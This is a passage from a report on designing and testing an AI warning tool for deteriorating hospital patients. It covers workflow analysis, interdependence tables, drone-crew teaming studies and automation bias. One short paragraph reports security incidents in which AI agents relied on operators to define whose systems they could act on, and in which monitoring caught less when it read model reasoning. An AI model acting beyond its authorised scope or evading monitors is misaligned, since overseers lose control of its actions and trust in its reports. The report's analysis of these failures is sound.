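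On the ward, the constraints include how fast an infection can worsen, how many staff are on at night and who has the authority to call the response team. Staff could take several routes to the same patient within these constraints, including some that no nurse has yet tried. A tester can use these routes to write cases outside today's routine. But the analysis is slow, its diagrams are abstract, and most hospitals would need to hire someone who knows the method. Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, found that the outputs of the two methods complement each other well and saw benefit in using both on the same system.

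The critical decision method works from one real incident that tested a person's expertise. The interviewer goes over it with them in several passes. A nurse might first describe a patient who collapsed an hour after a normal set of readings. Next, she and the interviewer build a timeline and mark the points where she made a decision. On the third pass, the interviewer returns to each of those points and asks what she noticed, what she expected and what else she considered. On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks what would have been different if the patient had been asleep, or if a newly qualified nurse had been in charge.

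This is the best of the four methods for finding hard test cases and the small signs that experts act on, such as a change in skin colour that no monitor records. It is also the most prone to errors from faulty memory and hindsight, and a few dramatic stories can draw attention away from ordinary failures. Reviewing one incident in detail can take an hour, so the MITRE guide replaces this review with a quick request for an example, and omits even that if time is short.

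These methods require different levels of skill, and the sources disagree about how much is needed. AHRQ's *Cognitive Task Analysis* describes the wider family of methods for studying how people think at work as easy to use with little or no training, while McDermott and colleagues wrote their guide for professionals who already know how to draw out expert knowledge. The second view seems more realistic, since experts often leave out what they find obvious. A small team with a few weeks could reasonably build a hierarchical task analysis from observation and add several critical decision interviews for the hard cases.

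### Work as written and work as done

Every hospital has a written procedure for spotting deteriorating patients, and an analyst in a hurry might simply copy it. In Britain the procedure is usually based on NEWS2, a score from 0 to 20 that combines six signs: breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Staff should measure these signs more often as the score rises, and call for help when it reaches five.

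Smith and colleagues compared such a policy with what they saw. Of the 499 items they recorded, each an episode of behaviour or a set of readings, 210 (42%) departed from the policy. Healthcare assistants jotted readings on paper towels and entered them later, a whole bay at a time. Some wrote down the time a reading was due instead of the time they took it. Nurses who heard about a worrying reading often sent an assistant to repeat it, although the policy told them to check the patient themselves. One of the eleven kinds of departure got patients assessed sooner. A single person did all the observing, on two floors of one hospital, so the 42% shouldn't be applied to other wards, but the kinds of departure are a good list of things to look for.

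Wards also depart from the written schedule for readings. Under NEWS2, each patient has their own interval between readings, but fifteen of the sixteen wards in Hope and colleagues' observation study planned rounds at fixed times, and staff moved the rounds to fit around meals, handovers and doctors' visits. A four-hourly round suits the sickest patients least, because they need readings most often.

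The same study recorded 1,127 interruptions to the rounds. About a third were other jobs that staff had combined with the readings, such as asking about pain or taking a lunch order. Another 30% arose when patients asked nearby staff for something, such as a blanket or help getting to the toilet. Only 2% were urgent calls from elsewhere. Half of all interruptions lasted 27 seconds or less. A simulated ward that interrupts nurses only with emergencies would therefore put them under the wrong kind of pressure.

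Staff often enter data late for ordinary reasons. *Barriers to Success of Early Warning Systems* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2014) describes a study by Watson and colleagues at a children's hospital, where registered nurses charted vital signs an average of 36.5 minutes late and other staff 20 minutes late. Staff entered data at the bedside only 14% of the time. Nurses blamed slow logins and a shortage of working computers, and some preferred not to type in front of families.

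Some departures from the schedule are defensible. The nursing staff Hope and colleagues interviewed in 2019 sometimes let patients with dementia sleep through a scheduled reading, because waking them could leave them distressed and disturb the rest of the ward. Patients with chronic lung disease can score high every day, so staff got a doctor to note that hourly readings were unnecessary. A tester who treats these departures as errors will design a test that doesn't match how the ward works.

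### When the AI system changes the work

The most serious objection to workflow analysis is that it studies work the new system will replace. The analysis above describes the ward before the tool arrives. Once nurses get warnings on their phones, they may take readings less often, assume a patient is well when no warning comes, or enter data sooner to get an answer.

Some evidence supports the objection. When the hospital in the 2019 interview study began ranking wards on whether readings were on time, some staff started using a device setting that stopped the overdue warning without a reading, so the data no longer matched the practice. One ward in the 2025 study timed its rounds to finish before the software flagged readings as late. SafeTeam Consortium cites a broader pattern, which David Woods and Sidney Dekker call the law of stretched systems, that when a tool frees up time, organisations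 tend to fill it with more work.

Some tools take the workflow itself as input. Patient Safety Solutions describes a warning system called CONCERN whose model uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to identify patients at risk. If nurses begin to chart differently because of its warnings, the model's input will differ from its training data.

Smith and colleagues provide some evidence of how much of an old workflow analysis still holds after a new system is introduced. Their hospital replaced paper charts with an electronic record halfway through the study, and they waited three months for staff to adjust before observing them again. Departures from policy in recording and scoring fell from 53 of 118 items to 28 of 131, largely because the computer did the arithmetic. Departures in rechecking patients who looked unwell hardly changed, from 48 of 75 items to 45 of 74. The paper towels also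 remained in use. The electronic record changed the steps it was directly involved in and left others much as they were, but an AI system that directs staff's attention could affect more of the workflow.

One reply to the objection is to analyse the envisioned work. McDermott and colleagues have the interviewer read a short standard description of the planned system, then ask how the person would work with it as a partner and what would worry them. They also advise reassuring people that the system won't replace them, which interviewers should say only if it is true. The answers are guesses about an unfamiliar tool, so they are more useful as a source of test conditions than as a forecast.

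Prototypes give firmer evidence. Long before the model is ready, a researcher can send imitation warnings to nurses' phones during a simulated shift and see whether they notice. The National Academies contrast the Thai tool with successful machine learning systems for clinicians, studied by Singer and colleagues, whose developers went back and forth with users throughout development. Those systems were picked because they had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how much working with users contributed to their success.

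The remaining option is to repeat the workflow analysis after the system is introduced and the novelty has worn off, then compare the new description with the original step by step. Application logs can show where to look first. Any step that has changed needs new test cases, even if the model is the same.

### The ward from first reading to response team

The invented ward's workflow has seven steps: staff take the vital signs, someone enters them, the tool scores them, the phone shows an alert, a nurse assesses the patient, the nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor or nurse sends for the response team. An error at one step passes to the next. Reeder and Chartnetzki (2023), in *T&E of Complex AI Use Cases*, make this point about software that reads, translates and sorts foreign documents, and add that the component with the best score may not be the best one for the whole chain. On the ward,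 if staff miscount a patient's breathing rate, someone enters the wrong number and even a perfect model will score it.

The delay between taking a reading and entering it is easy to overlook because stored records may not show it at all. Han, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, measured this delay at a South Korean cancer hospital. It averaged 44.7 minutes when nurses entered readings by hand and 4.3 minutes after the hospital introduced monitors that sent most readings straight to the record.

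Suppose that a reading at 14:00 shows a patient getting worse, a nurse enters it at 14:40, and the patient goes to intensive care at 15:30. If the stored record carries the time of measurement, a test on that record credits the tool with a warning 90 minutes ahead. On the ward, the tool knew nothing until 14:40, so the real warning time was 50 minutes. In general, with *d* as the delay in entry,

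warning time in use = warning time in the test − *d*

Now suppose the developer counts a warning as useful if it comes at least an hour before intensive care, and that the warning times in the test are spread evenly between 0 and 200 minutes. In the test, 70% of the warnings will count as useful. With the same model and patients, a 40-minute delay reduces this to 50%, because only warnings that came at least 100 minutes ahead in the test still leave an hour.

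A tester therefore has to find out which event the time in the record refers to. In the hospital from the 2019 interviews, the device stamped each set of measurements when the nurse finished entering it, so replaying those records would deliver the data at the right moment. If a chart instead holds the time a reading was due, the tool can look faster than it could be on any ward. An observer with a clock can check what the recorded times refer to. In *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, a trained observer noted when staff took each measurement, and the researchers compared those times with the ones in the record.

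A 40-minute delay in the data can delay care by less than 40 minutes. In Han's hospital, the average time from measurement to the response team's examination fell by only about 14 minutes, from 41.8 to 27.5, when the monitors arrived. Staff could also call the team directly, without waiting for the record. The 14 minutes is a rough figure because it comes from a before-and-after comparison of 37 patients who needed the team at a single hospital. It is still a reason to test cases where the nurse is already worried, since a warning may then add as little as an Epic sepsis alert that follows an antibiotic order.

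Cleaning the records creates another problem. Developers like complete sets of readings, but dropping the incomplete ones would remove a disproportionate share of the readings that matter most. In *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets from 200 surgical patients and found values that should have raised an alert in 15.1% of the incomplete sets, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones.

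The later steps depend more on people. Readings entered in a batch may set off several alerts at once while the nurse is helping someone to the toilet. She may go to the patient or send an assistant. She may find the doctor in the ward office, or page one and wait by the telephone. Smith's team also saw nurses fail to call the response team about patients that team already knew, perhaps because the nurses assumed it was already dealing with the problem.

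The table lists the test conditions that follow from these observations. Working out what each person needs from the tool at each step and combining the conditions into a manageable number of test cases are separate tasks.

| Step | What varies in practice | What a test must vary |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs taken | Who takes them; whether meals, sleep or ward rounds delay them; whether anyone really counts the breaths | Staff role, gaps between readings, errors in breathing rate |
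| Readings entered | At once or later from paper; one patient or a whole bay; complete or partial | Delay, batching, missing values, wrong times |
| Tool scores the patient | Age of the readings; patients whose usual values look abnormal | Old and partial data, chronic illness |
| Alert shown | What the nurse is doing; how many alerts arrive together | Small interruptions, clusters of alerts, a phone out of reach |
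| Patient assessed | The nurse goes, sends an assistant or waits | Experience of the responder, workload, whether staff are already worried |
| Doctor called | In person or by pager; the doctor comes, delays or disagrees | Time to reply, a doctor who declines to come |
| Response team sent | Staff call before any alert, after it or not at all | Patients the team already knows, calls that come before the alert |

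## Mapping how people and the AI system depend on one another

A tester needs a list of who or what carries out each of the seven steps on the ward, but that list leaves out what each party needs from the others and who could step in when one of them fails. Two wards can have the same task list and still work differently. On one, the healthcare assistant tells the nurse that a patient looks grey, while on the other she only enters his numbers. The warning tool will probably matter more on the second ward, and a tester with only the task list would have no reason to expect a difference.

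Two people lifting a couch together need a signal such as "lift on 3", as *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) points out. If they are sharing a hammer instead, the one waiting may only need to see that it is free.

### Required and opportunistic dependence

In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence, according to how the output of one unit affects another. In pooled interdependence, the units work separately but contribute to the same whole and often share resources. Two nurses at opposite ends of the ward don't need each other's readings, but they share one response team. In sequential interdependence, one party's output is the next party's input, as when an assistant enters a reading and the tool scores it. In reciprocal interdependence, outputs go back and forth. For example, a nurse rechecks a patient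 after an alert, and her new reading changes the score, which may clear the alert or make it more urgent.

Stored records can reproduce sequential dependence, because the readings arrive in order and the tool scores them. But those readings stay the same whatever the tool does, so testing reciprocal dependence requires real staff and a patient, real or simulated, whose condition responds to what they do.

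*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work with people. Johnson and colleagues consider Thompson's types relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely on one task. They define interdependence as "the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on" to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Some of those dependencies are required ("hard") and others are opportunistic ("soft").

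A hard dependence usually exists because one party lacks something it needs to do the job alone, such as a skill, a piece of knowledge or enough time. The ward tool can't take a blood pressure, so somebody has to. A soft dependence exists where a party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as the assistant's remark about the man in bed six. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones, though they offer no data for this. Soft dependencies are harder to test, because removing required support visibly stops the work, while removing optional help may only make it a little slower or less reliable, which can take many runs to detect.

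Meeting one need often creates a new dependence. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a hospital that buys a tool to monitor its patients needs data to be entered promptly, which mattered less when nurses judged patients at the bedside.

### Observability, predictability and directability

For a relationship like this to work, each party must be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate it and influence it. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability.

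Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to the others, who must also be able to interpret them. On the ward, a silent phone can mean that a patient is well, or that the tool has received nothing for three hours because his latest readings are still on a paper towel. The nurse can't tell which unless the screen shows the age of the last reading.

A person or system is predictable when it acts consistently enough that others can plan around its actions. Suppose that after a nurse acknowledges an alert, the tool holds back further alerts about that patient for an hour. A nurse who doesn't know this may acknowledge the first alert, leave to finish a dressing and count on a second alert if the patient gets worse.

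Directability means being able to change what another party does, by a command or something gentler such as a warning. A nurse may know that a patient with chronic lung disease always scores high but have no way to enter that into the tool, so the alerts continue all night. If she mutes the phone, the tool loses its only way to direct her.

A designer needs to provide enough of each quality to support the relationship, but providing more can make the system worse. For example, a screen that shows everything may make it hard for a nurse to find the one number they need.

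### Filling in the table

Johnson and colleagues use an interdependence analysis table to find these relationships. The analyst first copies the subtasks from a hierarchical task analysis into the left-hand column, then lists next to each subtask the capacities it requires, including knowledge, the ability to sense something, the authority to decide, and time.

The remaining columns hold alternative ways of dividing the work. Each alternative assigns the subtask to a different performer, with one or more supporters that might help. The analyst then rates each performer and supporter using four colours, which have different meanings for the two roles.

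| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Here are three rows for the invented ward, with an experienced nurse on a day shift.

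| Subtask and capacities needed | People lead: performer | People lead: supporters | Tool leads: performer | Tool leads: supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the breathing rate (sight of the patient, an undisturbed minute) | Assistant: yellow | Nurse: yellow (can recount). Tool: yellow (can query an unlikely number) | Tool: red | Assistant and nurse: orange (must count for it) |
| Spot a decline (current readings, attention to every patient) | Nurse: yellow | Assistant: yellow (mentions who looks worse). Tool: yellow (scores every entry) | Tool: orange | Assistant: orange (enters the readings). Nurse: yellow (sees signs that never reach the record) |
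| Decide whether to call the doctor (knowing what is normal for this patient, authority to call) | Nurse: green | Assistant: red. Tool: green (shows the trend at once) | Tool: orange | Assistant: red. Nurse: orange (supplies the knowledge and the authority) |

The analyst reads across each row. An orange or red performer beside an orange supporter marks a hard dependence, where the performer can't do the task without the supporter. For example, the tool can't spot a decline until somebody enters readings. When the performer is red, as in the first row, the supporter is doing the job, and the hospital should drop that option unless it buys a sensor.

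When the performer and supporter are both yellow, the dependence is soft and affects reliability. The assistant sometimes miscounts, and either the nurse or the tool might catch the error. When both are green, the dependence is also soft but affects only speed. If the rating in the third row is right, taking the trend display away from an experienced nurse should slow her decisions without making them worse.

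The most worrying pattern is a performer that isn't green and whose supporters are all red, because nobody can help it. A capacity with this pattern should get the most rigorous component testing. Johnson and colleagues found one when preparing a robot for a competition. The human operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, since signals took at least half a second to arrive, so the team put much of its effort into making the walking software reliable.

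For each relationship worth supporting, the analyst then writes down who must see, predict or direct what. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The person had to be able to see the obstacle, the answer had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask reliably before going ahead. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so a tester would want a test case in which the person is slow to reply.

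### Turning the colours into test cases

Each pattern predicts what will happen when a relationship fails, and a tester can check the prediction by causing that failure on purpose. These tests should start in a simulated ward, because several of them would endanger real patients.

For a yellow supporter, the tester withholds the support. The assistant in the simulation doesn't mention how patients look, and the tester counts how many declines the nurse and the tool miss between them. For an orange supporter, the tester delays the message, for instance by entering readings 40 minutes late, and times how long the nurse takes to reach the bedside. Wherever the tool has a part, the tester has it make both kinds of error, sending no alert for a patient who is plainly getting worse and an urgent alert for one who is fine.

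Green ratings need checking too, because they usually describe a particular person. The tester replaces the experienced nurse with an agency nurse on her first night, who may not know what is normal for each patient on the ward. If she doesn't, the green in the third row becomes yellow or orange, and the trend display may affect which patients she calls about as well as how fast she calls.

In the last kind of case, a patient interrupts a handoff by asking for help getting to the toilet while the nurse is telling the doctor about a different patient. The tester records what the doctor never hears and whether anyone notices.

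Each disrupted case needs a matching case with the same simulated patient and no disruption, so that the difference in outcomes estimates how much the relationship contributes. Suppose nurses reach 36 of 40 patients in time when nothing is disrupted and 30 when the assistant withholds her remarks. Her remarks then account for six of the 40 patients, an effect that can't be seen by measuring the tool's accuracy.

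Removing one support at a time can miss a problem when two supports cover the same weakness. Suppose the assistant miscounts 20% of the time, and the nurse and the tool each independently catch half of the errors. Then 5% of the counts remain wrong. Removing either check raises this to 10%, so each looks modestly useful, but removing both raises it to 20%. A busy night when the network fails could easily remove both. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a wrong count that looks normal will probably get past both checks.

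### Function allocation and invisible work

Dividing tasks between people and machines is called function allocation. One of its earliest methods is the Fitts list. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* explains that the list separates what humans do better from what machines do better. A designer following it would probably give the arithmetic and round-the-clock monitoring to the tool and leave the judgement to the nurse.

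Dividing tasks among agents creates new tasks. *Requirements for effective function allocation* distinguishes taskwork, the work a team must do to meet its goals, from teamwork, the coordination needed once several agents share that work. Each agent must be able to perform every function it is assigned, and also to handle all of them together, including the teamwork. A nurse may be able to answer an alert, give medicines and correct a wrong entry in the record, but not all in the same ten minutes.

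Much of this extra work doesn't appear on any rota or task list. It can grow quickly when a machine carries out a task and a person is responsible for the result, a mismatch that David Woods identified in 1985. The responsible person has to find out what the machine did, monitor it and sometimes intervene. On the ward, the tool monitors the patients, but the nurse has to explain herself if one of them collapses without warning. So she checks that the latest readings have arrived, and she looks in on patients when she doubts that the lack of an alert on her phone means they are well. If this takes a minute per patient on each four-hourly round, a nurse with ten patients spends half an hour of a twelve-hour shift on it.

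A test that measures only how fast nurses answer alerts will miss that half hour. The tester can find it by timing all of the nurses' checks, with and without the tool, including checks on patients who have no alert. A simulation may still understate the time, because nurses working on mannequins won't face an inquiry if something goes wrong.

Across a whole organisation, invisible work may cost more than the machine saves. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) describe an "autonomy paradox" at the US Department of Defense, where investment in autonomous systems raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They argue that technology designed without regard to teamwork can require more people, training and expertise.

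### The robotics challenge

Johnson and colleagues tried out their table in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a tap and open a valve; and drive a car along a road with obstacles. Each task had five versions, whose details DARPA kept secret beforehand, and teams had 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA also restricted the flow of data between operator and robot, to encourage teams to build robots that could act alone.

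The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which included Johnson, accepted the penalty for using more data and designed its system so that the operator and the robot could work together. It won with 52 of 60 points. Among the 26 qualifying teams, the runner-up scored 39 and the ninth-placed team scored 23.

The hose task shows how the table helped. The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, but the attempts kept failing. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the automation had removed the operator's chance to check it. The team then let the operator go through the sequence one step at a time, but a failed step still meant starting over. In the final version, the operator could pause, change, repeat or skip any step. Over the five hose runs, the team used 50 of these scripted sequences, and only half ran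 without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

Picking test cases by how common they are can miss rare actions that a team depends on. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arm. For the other 1% they set the joints individually, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The victory is weak evidence for the table's value. It was a single entry by the method's inventors, and the teams must have differed in many other ways, such as programming skill. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the table. The grasping script example is more persuasive because the robot and the task stayed the same while the support for the operator changed, though it was not a controlled experiment.

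### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

A better comparison is a drone simulator experiment in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer coordinated by text chat to photograph targets. For each target, the navigator told the pilot what was coming, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared thirty crews. The pilot was a program built on a model of human thinking in ten crews, an inexperienced human in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

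| Average result | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

On mission score alone, the program was as good as a novice, since the gap between 293 and 249 could be due to chance. In the other rows, however, crews with the program handled targets less efficiently, told one another less about how things were going and had to repeat more requests. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), a journal article, reports the same pattern of similar mission scores but lower efficiency. The experimenter's crews did best on every row, which suggests that a pilot who passes on information at the right time helps a crew a great deal, although the experimenter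 also had more practice at flying.

According to the National Academies' summary of the study, the program volunteered less information than human teammates did, and the people in its crews also became less forthcoming over time. The program's behaviour seems to have spread to them. A test would miss this if it were too short or recorded only exchanges between each person and the machine. On the ward, testing for this effect would mean checking whether, after a few months with the tool, nurses and assistants still tell each other which patients look unwell.

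Two features of the experiment made the program look better than it might have in use. The researchers gave participants a template for their messages to the program because it handled the variety of ordinary language poorly. In four of its fifty missions, the program stopped responding for technical reasons, however well the crew wrote to it. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and filled them in statistically. That is defensible in a study of coordination, but anyone deciding whether to put the program in a real crew should count those missions as failures.

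People's beliefs about a teammate also matter. In an earlier experiment in the same project, the researchers told some crews that their third member, who was human, was a synthetic agent. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports preliminary observations that the others tended to ignore this person and wrote tersely. A researcher who secretly plays the part of an unfinished AI system should therefore tell participants exactly what future users will be told about it.

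### Recovery from staged disruptions

Cooke and colleagues also gave the crews "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high for the experimenter's crews as for the novices' crews. Crews with the program overcame the fewest, but the difference between them and the novices' crews was not statistically significant.

Counting successes doesn't show how a team recovers. A method by Gorman and colleagues (2019), which the National Academies describe, tracks both the people and the machine before, during and after a disturbance in a simulator, to reveal unanticipated dependencies. In a simple version for the ward, the tester would cut the network for twenty minutes and record how often staff take and enter readings in the hour before, during the cut and in the hours after. The tester could report how long the ward took to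 return to its earlier pace and how many patients went unscored in the meantime. If nurses stop taking readings when alerts stop reaching their phones, they depend on the tool for reminders as well as warnings, and the table needs a row for that dependency.

These measures are not yet well established. The National Academies called the method promising but wanted more research before anyone relies on it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, acknowledges that the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". For now, a tester can compare two designs under the same disruption but has no accepted standard for how fast recovery should be.

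### Good scores without cooperation, and language-model agents

Newer AI players can score well with a person while hardly cooperating. *Who Is Helping Whom?* examined teams of people and trained agents in Overcooked, a video game about preparing meals in a shared kitchen. The study described each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, to count how often one player's action depended on the other's. Interdependence was consistently low, though earlier work had taken the agents' high scores as a sign of cooperation. Teams with better scores didn't necessarily work together better.

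A team can do well with low interdependence. Two cooks who keep out of each other's way, for example, may produce plenty of soup. But their score then gives little idea of what will happen when one of them needs help.

Those agents were specialised game players. An agent built on a language model can read and write ordinary text, so it would probably not need the template that the synthetic pilot's crews used. That ability doesn't guarantee that it will volunteer the right information at the right time, but the measures used for the drone crews would be well suited to testing this.

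Anthropic's security incidents show what the analysis might reveal about such agents. The models depended on the operator to tell them whose systems they could act on, a hard dependence that nobody had written down. Greater observability also didn't improve monitoring, since the monitoring software caught far less when it could read the model's reasoning. A tester should therefore test the supervisor, whether human or software, with and without the agent's explanations.

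### Objections to the table

The colours are subjective, and two analysts may well disagree. In the drone study, two experimenters rated the quality of each crew's coordination on a five-point scale, and their agreement was 0.36 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two experimenters in the same study tagged specific behaviours, such as repeating a request, agreement reached 0.77. Colour ratings look more like the quality ratings than the behaviour tags. Yellow is also too broad, since it fits both a performer who fails one time in a thousand and one who fails one time in three.

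It helps to have two people rate separately and to put an estimated failure rate in each cell. More importantly, the ratings are only used to choose what to test. If a yellow rating is wrong, the tester wastes some runs and can then correct it from the results. A wrong red rating is more dangerous because it can keep a relationship from being tested at all, so the red ratings are worth debating.

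The table also grows quickly. If each of *n* roles takes a turn as performer while the others support, every capacity needs *n*² ratings. With three roles and 21 capacities, that is 189 ratings. Adding the doctor and the response team raises the total to 525, and rating day and night separately doubles it. The robotics team needed only two roles, an operator and a robot. A hospital would have to leave out performers it would never use and steps whose failure does little harm. Researchers at the same Florida institute have since moved to what *Interdependence design principles in practice* calls joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can run. They demonstrated the graphs with teams of drones and ground robots playing capture the flag. The graphs should help engineers building such teams, but a ward manager would probably find a short table more useful.

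The analysis doesn't depend on thinking of the tool as a "teammate". Johnson and colleagues explain their definition of interdependence with a railway engine and a cargo car, which rely on each other to move freight and have no intentions. A more basic complaint is that "teammate" is the wrong model for a tool, and this is a fair criticism of the word. The warning tool doesn't care whether the patient lives, and nurses who think of it as a colleague may expect it to warn them about things it can't detect. Testers would do well to keep the word out of the briefing.

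## Choosing test participants: how novices and experts decide

In the interdependence table, an experienced nurse needs no help deciding when to call the doctor, while an agency nurse on her first night may depend on the tool's trend display. A tester who recruits only experienced nurses will probably find that the display makes little difference to which patients they call about, while one who recruits only agency nurses may find that it makes a large difference. To choose participants well, a tester needs to know how experts and novices decide and how a machine's advice affects each group.

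### Recognition, bias and feedback

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions, given that they seldom have time to compare options. The researchers expected each commander to weigh up two options, but most considered only one. The commander recognised the kind of fire, and a plausible action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, he adjusted it, and he looked for another action only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The study is one of the starting points of *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), in which Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for demonstrating errors of judgement, tried to work out when to trust professionals' intuitions.

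Nurses in newborn intensive care could spot babies developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about specific incidents, using the critical decision method, revealed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. An expert who overrules a warning tool may similarly know something that isn't in the tool's data. A novice recognises fewer patterns, so they may think of no option except the tool's suggestion and may not know enough to imagine how it could go wrong.

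Kahneman started from research less favorable to experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas forecast the same outcomes, and the formulas did better in almost all of them. A later review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. People do worse partly because they often judge the same case differently when they see it twice.

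Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only where the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine are regular enough, but picking individual shares isn't. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

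Confidence is a poor guide to expertise, because correct and mistaken intuitions can feel the same. The same person can also be expert at some tasks and not others. James Shanteau's review of professions listed nurses and physicians both among those whose experts perform well and among those whose experts don't, depending on the task. Testers should therefore ask what feedback participants have had on the particular decision in the test, since years in the job are only a rough substitute.

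On the invented ward, a nurse who answers a false alarm finds the patient well and learns within a minute that the tool was wrong. But if the tool fails to flag a patient who collapses on the next shift, she may never hear of it. After several months she will probably know much more about the tool's false alarms than its misses, and she may start to discount correct alerts.

### How a machine's advice changes decisions

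Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Kahneman and Klein describe asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group the same question with $30,000, before both groups estimate the average price. They expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000. People in such experiments confidently deny that the number affected them, so asking nurses whether the tool's score swayed them won't reveal whether it did. A better test would show nurses the same simulated patient, with a high score for some, a low score for others and no score for the rest.

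Testers can also detect anchoring by having participants write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. This shows who changed their mind, but it makes participants think first, which they won't be asked to do on the ward. Testers who use this method should run a second group that skips this step.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this bias, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

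| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is *r*, the share of wrong outputs that users correct, and the middle column is 1 − *o*, the share of correct outputs that users keep. With a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as in those 40 cases, the earlier formula for *J* gives 61.7% correct final ratings for inexperienced readers and 71.3% for very experienced ones. If the tool were 95% accurate and readers behaved the same way, the figures would be 76.7% and 80.5%. The advantage of experience would shrink from almost ten percentage points to under four, because there would be fewer errors to catch. In practice, readers' behaviour probably would change, since people check a reliable tool less.

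Inexperienced readers also accepted false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Without AI, they rated the scans in question as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

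Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this algorithmic aversion. Past experience may contribute. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, a senior radiologist warned the researchers that older detection software had let down many colleagues, who might distrust anything similar. The researchers therefore recorded how much experience participants had with such tools and with reading mammograms, and how recent each kind of experience was. Any tester could add those four questions to a recruitment form.

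Two people can also read the tool in the same way and act differently because they weigh risks differently. Suppose a nurse thinks that missing a decline is L times as bad as calling the doctor for nothing. She should call when the chance of a decline, *p*, satisfies

*p* > 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 20, she should call when the chance of deterioration exceeds about 5%. A colleague who dreads waking the doctor, and for whom L is 5, should wait until it exceeds about 17%. If both believe that a patient has a 10% chance of deteriorating, she will call and her colleague will wait, though neither has misunderstood the tool. In a simulation, the doctor is an actor and no patient can die, so both L and the decisions may change.

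The tester should therefore record what participants believe separately from what they do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee still put the image in the right BI-RADS category, 19.4% of the trainees' decisions about what to do next changed to follow the AI. A test that scored only the categories would have missed these changes.

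### Whether AI helps novices more than experts

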